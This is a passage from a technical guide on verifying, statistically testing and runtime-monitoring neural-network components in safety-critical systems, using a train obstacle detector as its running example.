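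A network's behaviour can change even when its test score does not. Suppose the original network and its compressed version each miss 500 obstacles in 10,000 images, but 200 of those the compressed network misses are ones the original found. If those 200 include most of the people lying down, the compressed network is far more dangerous despite having the same score. The team should therefore compare the two networks image by image, and again for each operating condition.

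Before converting a trained model, developers following EASA's procedure set tolerances for how far the converted model's outputs may differ from the original's. They then identify every conversion step and check its effect. If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour or performance, they must repeat the learning checks. They must also examine differences between the training computer and the final one, such as different mathematical libraries, unless they do the complete verification on the final hardware.

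The last option is easier to defend, although it may be slow on a small computer. It also covers timing problems. EASA notes that existing aviation guidance does not account for some features of graphics processors, the chips that run many neural networks. These features include operations whose timing or order can vary between runs.

### What it takes to prove local robustness

All these tests check only a sample of possible inputs. In its standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023) states that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires formal analysis. Formal verification treats the network as a mathematical function and tries to prove that a statement is true for every input in a defined set.

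The statement that researchers study most is local robustness. Let x₀ be an image that the network correctly assigns to class c, and let fₖ(x) be its score for class k. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

f_c(x) > fₖ(x) for every other class k and every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

In words, no change of at most ε to each pixel value can alter the answer. For small ε, this property is closer to what EASA calls stability of the trained model, despite its name.

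Testing every such image is impossible, so a proof has to cover all of them at once. A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 values. If each can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3⁸¹¹² variants, a number with almost 3,900 digits.

The simplest method is to calculate with ranges in place of numbers. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. It has two hidden units and one output:

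h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
y = h₂ − h₁

The operating limits require y to be at most 0.7. The smallest possible x₁ − x₂ is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h₁ lies in [0.1, 0.5]. Similarly, h₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9]. The lowest y is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the highest is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The method cannot prove the requirement because 0.8 is above the limit, even though the requirement is true. Both hidden units are always positive here, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and the true range is [0.2, 0.6]. The calculated range was too wide because the method treated h₁ and h₂ as independent. To reach 0.8, x₁ would have to be 0.6 in one unit and 0.4 in the other at the same time.

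Verifiers have two main ways to tighten such a range. The first is to split the problem. If x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.5], then h₁ is in [0.1, 0.4] and h₂ in [0.5, 0.8], so y is at most 0.7. If x₁ lies in [0.5, 0.6], then h₁ is in [0.2, 0.5] and h₂ in [0.6, 0.9], and y is again at most 0.7. The two halves cover every input, so one split completes the proof.

The second method keeps formulas instead of plain ranges. If a verifier carries x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ through to the output, x₁ cancels and the verifier gets the exact range without splitting. This becomes harder when a unit can be on either side of zero. If z can range from −1 to 3, max(0, z) has a bend, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is 3(z + 1)/4, which gives 0.75 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. Such errors add up over many layers.

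The verifier can remove the error by splitting the unit into the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0. Each split may double the work, so 300 undecided units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases in the worst case, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools avoid most of these cases by combining the two methods, splitting only where the straight lines are too loose. If a tool runs out of time, the property remains undecided.

### From ACAS Xu to thirteen competing tools

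Aircraft collision avoidance was the first well-known success. ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defined ten properties for these networks and introduced a verifier to check them. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

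Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Having so few inputs makes verification much easier, because a verifier can divide the five-dimensional input space into boxes and check each one. Even so, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the current results from an annual contest for verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Four of the ACAS Xu properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample need not mean that a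 network gives dangerous advice, because Katz and colleagues had intended some properties for only some of the networks.

The contest has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won in both years and solved 3,164 of the 2026 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in 2026. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded errors.

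The table shows the winner's results on seven of the sets.

| Networks | Size | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Advice is appropriate for the encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 parameters | Estimate changes as it should with the sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
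| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Class stays the same when chosen pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | Class stays the same when any pixel changes by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | seven-layer networks | Class stays the same under small changes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | Class stays the same under small changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

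Some organisers removed easy problems from their sets in advance, so these figures do not measure how often a verifier succeeds on a typical image. The results also suggest that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool proved all 18 properties set for VGGNet-16. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves most of the network's units almost fixed. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, multiply computed values together, and straight-line bounds fit these products less tightly.

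An ordinary test set would not have revealed how fragile the traffic-sign networks are. Two of the three classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but no tool could prove local robustness for any of the chosen images, and the winning tool found a counterexample in 36 of the 45 problems. However, these networks are unusual in that their parameters are mostly +1 or −1, and the problems used only three images per network, with five sizes of change.

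### How much a proof covers

The National Academies committee's complaint that researchers had proved properties only of small networks and small images still largely holds in practice, although the result for VGGNet-16, whose inputs have 150,528 values, weakens it. The contest network closest to the one on the train is an object detector whose input is several hundred times smaller than a high-definition frame. The proofs also cover only very small changes. In one set of 100 problems about recognising objects indoors, the winner solved 99, but the camera was allowed to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a tiny fraction of a degree, which is far less than the vibration of a moving train.

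A proof of local robustness also covers only images very similar to the one tested, so even a thousand such proofs provide no guarantee for the next image from the camera. EASA considers formal methods promising for its robustness objective but currently limited to such local evaluations. ACAS Xu avoids this limit because engineers can describe a whole class of encounters as ranges of distance, angle and speed, whereas nobody can describe "every image with a person on the track" as ranges of pixel values.

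Some researchers work around this by placing a second network in front of the one they want to check. In a problem set on vehicle obstacles, a generator network draws a camera image from five numbers, which are the distance to the obstacle and four variations in the scene. The verifier then checks, for whole ranges of these numbers, whether a second network estimates the distance correctly from the image. The winner decided 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. This property is much closer to what a railway would like to prove. But the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so the team has to show that these resemble real ones, just as it does for a simulator.

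Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them considerably less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. When the network had to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel value, it classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the answer for 66.0%. For changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of images correctly on this test. A railway would be unlikely to accept a detector that misses many more people in exchange for proofs about tiny changes to the pixels.

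The tools can be wrong. In the contest, a result that a property holds counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, an entrant, samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are not guaranteed to be correct, but SobolBox received full points for 115 of them on ACAS Xu. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may have found a better method, but the contest results cannot confirm this. The organisers of that set had removed the images with easily found counterexamples. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other sets.

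Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a team that relies on formal verification should use at least two independent tools and test them on networks with known faults, as in mutation analysis. One of the contest's sets does this with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and even α,β-CROWN got one result wrong on it.

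A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can run the network on it and check the output. Verifiers may therefore be most useful to a camera team as a source of test cases. In a draft specification on verifying AI systems, ISO/IEC (2025) also treats formal methods as a complement to testing and a way to generate more tests.

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A counterexample very close to the limit can be valid on one machine and invalid on another, so the contest had to adopt a special rule for outputs within 0.0001 of the limit. Rounding matters more after compression. If the verifier proves that the correct class always leads by at least 0.5, and compression changes no score by more than 0.1, the lead is still at least 0.3 and the proof also holds for the compressed network. If the proved lead is only 0.05, the team has to verify the compressed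 network itself. The contest's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that involve two networks, so an engineer could use it to state that the outputs of the original and compressed detectors never differ by more than 0.1 within a given set of inputs. EASA expects that developers will need formal methods of this kind to show that conversion has preserved a model's properties.

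## How many passed tests are enough

Nobody can yet prove that a neural network will find every obstacle in camera images, so a team has to decide how many passed tests are enough. It can calculate an exact number statistically, provided the testers draw the tests at random from the conditions of use and nobody has adjusted the component to suit them.

### Where 2,995 comes from

Suppose the train's detector may miss at most one obstacle in 1,000. Each test is a complete approach to an obstacle, and the detector fails if it reports the obstacle too late for the train to stop. A detector with failure probability p passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector exactly at the limit (p = 0.001) would pass 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 passes are hardly evidence that a detector meets the limit.

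The team therefore picks a small probability α, often 0.05, and runs enough tests that a detector at the limit would pass them all with at most that probability. This means (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 tests without a failure. When p is small, 3/p is a good approximation.

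Engineers call this "95% confidence". According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), this means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that this particular detector meets the limit, but that probability also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before testing.

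If the team wants to allow one failure, it has to count the ways of getting either none or one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α.

For the same p and α, n rises to about 4,740. Allowing two failures takes about 6,300 tests.

The team must choose the permitted number of failures before testing starts. If it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then carries on to 4,740, a detector at the limit gets a second opportunity to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice, known as optional stopping, as a common way to spoil a statistical test. A sequential test avoids the problem because its rules for accepting, rejecting and continuing cover every possible stopping point. Even with no failures, though, it rarely finishes sooner than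 the zero-failure rule. At 99% confidence, it can do so only if the team accepts a chance of roughly 92% or more that a good system will be rejected.

The formula also multiplies probabilities, which is correct only for independent tests. Three thousand consecutive video frames of one fallen tree are much closer to one test than to three thousand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

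### Two careful testers with different answers

Wiesbrock gives an example of why the mix of tests matters. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and measures 86%. Both ran the tests correctly, but neither mix matches that in Germany, where the customer will use the classifier and there are about three dogs for every four cats. The accuracy in use is therefore 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95%, or 90.7%.

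The same problem affects language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asks nine questions from the easier set for every one from the harder set would get correct answers 87% of the time, while someone with the reverse mix would get them 59% of the time.

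Wiesbrock's solution attaches probabilities to the ODD. He starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur and their properties, which divides all possible situations into classes. He then assigns each class a probability of occurring in service. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class "black dog" has probability 1/7. He calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON, and testers draw their test cases from it at random.

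Nobody could fill in these probabilities by hand for a real railway. Modellers instead enter how often each value occurs on its own, such as the share of rainy hours, and use simple functions to describe how the values depend on each other, for example that fewer pedestrians are out when it rains. Algorithms then calculate the probabilities of the combinations. The modellers should keep splitting classes until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough model of the population is better than none.

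The frequencies may be uncertain, since a railway has few recorded obstacles. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which is about teams of language models, uses ranges for frequencies estimated from short usage logs. In the standard version of its method, if m of M recorded cases belong to a class, the class's share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number fixed in advance. With 2 night-time obstacles among 50 and s = 2, their share is between 3.8% and 7.7%. A cautious team would use whichever figure gives the higher failure rate.

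Wiesbrock's stopping rule differs from the zero-failure rule because he expects some failures. The team chooses a margin d and keeps testing until

n ≥ (z / d)² × p̂,

where p̂ is the observed failure rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It accepts the detector if p̂ is below the limit by more than d. With a limit of 0.001, an observed rate of 0.0005 and a margin of 0.00025, this takes about 30,700 tests, including some 15 failures. He also gives a version that controls both kinds of wrong decision. To reject a detector at the limit 95% of the time, and accept one twice as good 95% of the time, the team needs about 31,500 tests.

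That is ten times the 2,995 tests required by the zero-failure rule, but the smaller test often rejects good detectors. A detector that misses only 1 obstacle in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would pass all 2,995 tests only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock's formulas use a normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when there are only a few failures, so a team that expects at most one failure should use the exact formulas.

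### The case against combinatorial selection

Wiesbrock objects to choosing tests combinatorially, as in the pairwise coverage described earlier. Pairwise suites tend to use each value about equally often. With three kinds of precipitation in the train's ODD, roughly a third of the images would show heavy snow, even on a line that has snow ten days a year. He concludes that the pass rate of such a suite is not a valid measure of accuracy in service.

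He is right about the pass rate, but random sampling can miss rare situations. If one approach in 10,000 involves a person lying on the track in fog, a random set of 2,995 tests has only a 26% chance of including that situation, so a detector that always misses that person would usually pass. It makes sense to keep two suites, a combinatorial one to find failures and a random one to estimate how often they occur.

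Teams can also correct an unbalanced test set by reweighting it. They sort the existing tests into the classes of the PEON, calculate the failure rate in each class, and combine these rates, weighting each by the probability of its class in service. Both testers in Wiesbrock's example would then get 90.7%. But the reweighted result is less precise. The first tester has only 100 pictures of dogs, so the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions.

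Even when a sample is representative, its average can hide an unacceptable miss rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 10⁸. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸. With equal numbers of each, the average is about 10⁻⁸, so the detector passes. He would require the detector to meet the limit for each group separately, with a representative sample from each. Showing at most one miss in 1,000 for each of the train's five obstacle types takes 14,975 failure-free tests, and showing it for all 1,280 combinations of conditions takes 3.8 million.

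### Three billion hours

One miss in 1,000 is a modest target. For a critical failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the formula requires about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. Gleirscher and colleagues set a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for freight trains, which requires 30 million hours without a failure, or 100 trains running continuously for 34 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument for aircraft software. It considers a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

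They also examined whether software could become reliable enough as programmers fix its faults. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take around 340,000 years. Retraining a learning component is even less promising, because each improvement may bring new errors.

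Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in a form that is easy to remember. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Their complaint about the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour was that nobody could show that a complex program met it. They did not think the target itself absurd, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years.

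*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the injury rate is no higher would take only a few million miles without an injury.

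Fewer tests are needed if a lower confidence level is acceptable. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. In the train example, that reduces the required number of tests from 2,995 to 693, but a detector exactly at the limit would then pass half the time.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The most developed reply is that a team never starts from complete ignorance, because it has design reviews, proofs about parts of the system, tests of earlier versions and experience with similar products. The team can include this evidence in a Bayesian analysis through a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that it fixes before testing. But nobody can justify every detail of a prior, and an optimistic one can decide the result.

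Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0001". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a version for road tests of self-driving cars.

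Let a be the assessor's initial confidence, ε the target that it refers to, and b the limit that the team has to demonstrate, with ε smaller than b. The harshest prior puts all of a exactly at ε, where a good detector is as bad as it can be, and the rest just above b, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is at most b is at least

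a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With a = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001, this reaches 95% after 830 tests, little more than a quarter of the 2,995 that the ordinary formula requires. With a = 0.5, it takes about 3,270 tests, more than the ordinary formula requires. With a = 0.95, the team needs no tests. Most of the saving therefore comes from the assessor's opinion, and an auditor should spend at least as much time on that opinion as on the tests.

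It is hard to justify 90% from a track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, and only if the new product resembles the old ones. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn expert knowledge into a prior, and noted that small software changes can shift behaviour considerably. Until a standard method exists, they recommend a prior that favours no failure rate over another.

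A single failure can greatly increase the number of tests required. In the example with 90% initial confidence, suppose the assessor also assumes that no detector can have a failure rate below one in a million. One failure then raises the requirement from 830 tests to about 7,660. Without that assumption, good detectors are perfect under the harshest prior. One failure therefore shows that this detector is not a good one, and no number of later passes can restore the confidence.

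Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that the type of failure matters too. They studied a monitor in a self-driving car that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. In one case, the monitor failed after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and needed about 10¹³ more to regain 95% confidence. An analysis that combined the two types of error put the figure about a thousand times lower. This simplification made the result much too optimistic, although it had looked cautious.

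When they also let the assessor doubt that the tests were independent, confidence rose at first as failure-free results accumulated, but later fell towards zero. A very long run of passes may mean that conditions stayed easy, for example because every test took place in one dry summer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) had found the same effect. A team therefore gains more from spreading its tests over different seasons, lines and cameras than from running more of them in one place.

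### Testing faster, and counting obstacles

Computers are now cheap enough to make 30 million hours look possible, since ten thousand simulators running at ten times real speed would finish in 300 hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have moved the limit, but add that doubts about the test set-up and the oracle then matter more than the number of tests. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would make the detector unsafe, no number of simulated hours can raise the team's confidence above 99%.

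They also rejected the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand that other writers had attributed to them. The achievable figure depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

Teams can also save time by skipping the hours in which the failure cannot occur, such as when an obstacle detector faces an empty track. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, splits a failure rate into how often the triggering situation occurs and how often the system fails when it does. If a freight train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁷ critical failures per hour allows one miss in 10,000 obstacles. Showing this takes about 30,000 failure-free approaches instead of 30 million hours. Both parts are estimates, so the team has to split its 5% risk of error between them, which raises the number of approaches to about 37,000.

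This seems the most useful of the replies for a component that acts only occasionally. It is still a lot of work, because testing would take five years at 20 approaches a day and the staged obstacles have to resemble those found on the line. Importance sampling could reduce the number of approaches further, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had used it to justify fewer real test drives. They assessed ten ways of reducing road testing and concluded that none could replace it completely.

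### Redundant channels

In theory, redundancy reduces the number of tests even further. Showing that a complete system misses at most one obstacle in a million takes three million tests. If the system has two independent channels, each only has to miss no more than one in 1,000. Showing that takes about 3,700 tests per channel, with the allowed risk of a wrong conclusion split between them.

Butler and Finelli calculated how much a voting system's reliability depends on its programs failing independently. In their example, three programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the system's probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

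Testing can disprove independence much more easily than it can confirm it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would allow. But when channels are highly reliable, testing may not reveal that they are dependent. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 10⁵ hours and fail together once in 10⁷. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might assume independence and conclude that the joint rate was 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times too low. The statistical test of independence that Gleirscher and colleagues require for their train is therefore worth running, but confirming a joint rate of one in a million would still take three million tests.

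Littlewood and Strigini explain that separate development is not enough to make failures independent, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Two networks from different companies may both miss a grey coat against grey ballast. Channels that use different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar, are more likely to fail independently, although heavy snow can affect both.

### Releasing in stages

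If nobody can finish the tests before release, a railway could start with a few trains and add more as failure-free hours accumulate. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on this approach, called confidence bootstrapping, in which the evidence at each stage has to support only the next, limited period of operation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that the software will run without failure for a given future period, which the railway needs to decide whether to add trains.

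Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a railway with no prior evidence can be 95% sure after 1,000 failure-free hours that the next 53 will also be failure-free. If they are, the next period can be about 5% longer. Reaching 30 million hours takes about 200 such stages. Each has a 95% chance of success, but the chance of getting through all of them is only about 1 in 30,000. Staged release keeps the early exposure small, so a bad detector is likely to fail while few trains are using it, but this staging does not make a first failure unlikely.

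Real teams start with some evidence, so their prospects are better than that. The approach is most defensible when the first stages are also less harmful, with a driver on board or no passengers, and when the railway has decided in advance what it will do after a failure. It also requires a component that does not change. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between significant updates or changes in the environment, so the team may have to repeat tests after an update.

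### Using the same test set again

The 2,995 tests are valid evidence only about a detector that the developers chose without using those tests. For example, a detector that misses one obstacle in 500, twice the permitted rate, would fail about six of them. The developers could add pictures similar to those six to the training data, retrain the network and find that it now passes every test. But if the retraining corrected only those six situations, the true failure rate would have barely changed, and the detector would probably fail about six tests in a new random set of the same size.

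Developers can cause the same problem without looking at any pictures. If they submit 20 different detectors, all exactly at the limit, each to its own fresh set of 2,995 tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If they reported only a successful attempt, that result would look like strong evidence.

A team can allow for a known number of attempts by dividing α between them. With ten attempts, each gets 0.005 instead of 0.05, and the required number of passed tests rises from 2,995 to 5,296. The ten attempts can share one test set if the testers tell the developers only "pass" or "fail", because this gives the developers almost no information for fitting the next detector to the tests. Once the developers have seen which tests failed, this correction no longer works, and those tests belong in the training or validation set. The tester should keep the test set where the developers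 cannot reach it, record every attempt, and budget for new tests before seeing the first result.

### When the conditions change

A detector can become less reliable even when its parameters are frozen. For example, a detector might miss 1 obstacle in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. If 5% of the obstacles in the tests appeared at night, its overall failure rate is about 0.0006, below the limit of 0.001. If the operator then adds evening trains and the night-time share rises to 20%, the failure rate rises to about 0.0021, more than twice the limit. This change in the mix of conditions is called distribution shift, and the original 95% confidence does not account for it. Another 100,000 tests in the old proportions would not help, because they would only estimate the old failure rate more precisely.

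If the testers recorded the light conditions and ran enough tests at night, they can reweight the results for the new timetable before it starts. They can also test to a stricter failure rate from the beginning. If no condition becomes more than c times as common as in the tests, the failure rate can grow at most c-fold. A railway that wants to allow for any condition becoming four times as common would have to show a failure rate of at most 0.00025, which takes about 12,000 failure-free tests instead of 2,995.

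The margin does not help with a condition missing from the tests, such as ice on the lens, because there is no earlier failure rate to multiply.

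## Monitors for situations that testing missed

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches the component in use. Even if no test included ice on the camera lens, the monitor might detect that the images are blurred and then slow the train to 5 km/h. Slowing down doesn't make the detector more reliable, but it cuts the train's stopping distance from 110 metres to about 4, so a late detection does much less harm. This works only if the monitor detects the problem in time for a safe response.

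### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors check whether the system has left its ODD. For example, a visibility sensor could report that fog has reduced visibility below the detector's 120-metre limit. These monitors usually apply fixed rules to measured quantities, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

Out-of-distribution monitors compare each input with the training data and reject inputs that look unusual. Unlike an ODD monitor, they could flag an icy lens even if nobody had thought of ice. But the network may still classify an unusual image correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect monitor of this kind on 54 combinations of image sets and networks. For most combinations, the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network made those errors on images that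 resembled the training data. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly. The paper therefore recommends scoring monitors by how many of the component's errors they catch.

Output monitors check whether the component's output breaks a safety bound or a rule about what is physically possible. If the detector reports a tree at 80 metres in one frame and nothing in the next, the monitor can reject the second output, because the train has moved only 1.1 metres between frames. This check can't catch a tree that the detector never reports, because the outputs don't contradict each other.

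A monitor can also examine the network's internal values. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built such a monitor for a network that locates runway corners. They broke the network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns and separated those that follow the runway from those that follow haze or colour. Their monitor used 34 of the patterns to judge whether the network had found enough of the runway to be trusted. On an artificial set of test images it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

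### Switching to a simpler controller

When a learning component directly steers or drives a vehicle, engineers can pair it with a simple, verified backup controller and a switch that selects between them. This is called the Simplex architecture. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, engineers accept a less capable backup so that they can analyse its behaviour.

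Suppose a learning component chose the train's speed to save energy, and the backup could only apply the brakes. The switch must act well before the train passes a red signal. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states in which the vehicle has broken no rule yet from safe states, in which the backup can still prevent a violation. A train doing 40 km/h 50 metres before the signal has broken no rule, but it needs 88 metres of braking. If d is the distance to the signal, v the speed and a the braking rate, the state is safe when

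d ≥ v² / (2a).

Engineers must prove that the backup, starting from any safe state, keeps the train in safe states until it stops. They must also prove that the switch acts before the train can leave the safe states, whatever the learned controller commands. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual solution, which is to switch early, with a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long each time step lasts.

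Suppose the train's switch checks the state every 0.5 seconds and the brakes take another 1.5 seconds to act. At a steady 40 km/h, this two-second delay gives the same stopping distance as before, 110 metres. But a faulty controller might be accelerating the train. At 0.5 m/s², the train would travel 23 metres during the delay, reach 12.1 m/s and need another 105 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act 128 metres before the signal. This calculation assumes the learned controller's worst command, so it doesn't require any proof about the controller.

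For many vehicles, engineers cannot write the safe states as a formula. The switch can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state the next command would produce, and allow the command only if the manoeuvre ends safely. The simulation has to finish within the time step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such checks can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. If the backup proposes an unsafe plan, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed the check.

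These proofs apply to a model of the vehicle, and that model may be wrong. If wet leaves reduce the train's braking rate from 0.7 to 0.5 m/s², the switch has to act at 170 metres, and a proof for 128 metres no longer applies. Engineers can allow for this by proving safety over a range of braking rates. Assumptions about other road users are harder to defend. The method in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) assumes that another vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time, so its guarantee does not cover a vehicle that swerves.

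The team also has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional design never does. If the switch returns control as soon as the state is safe, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out the brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. Keeping the backup in control until the train has stopped avoids this.

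### Testing the monitor before release

Testers need to know how many dangers the monitor misses, how often it raises false alarms and how quickly it reacts. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed measures for the first two. In their simplest form, each is a share of all the test inputs:

- Safety gain: the component is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer.
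- Residual hazard: the component is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer.
- Availability cost: the component is right and the monitor rejects its answer.

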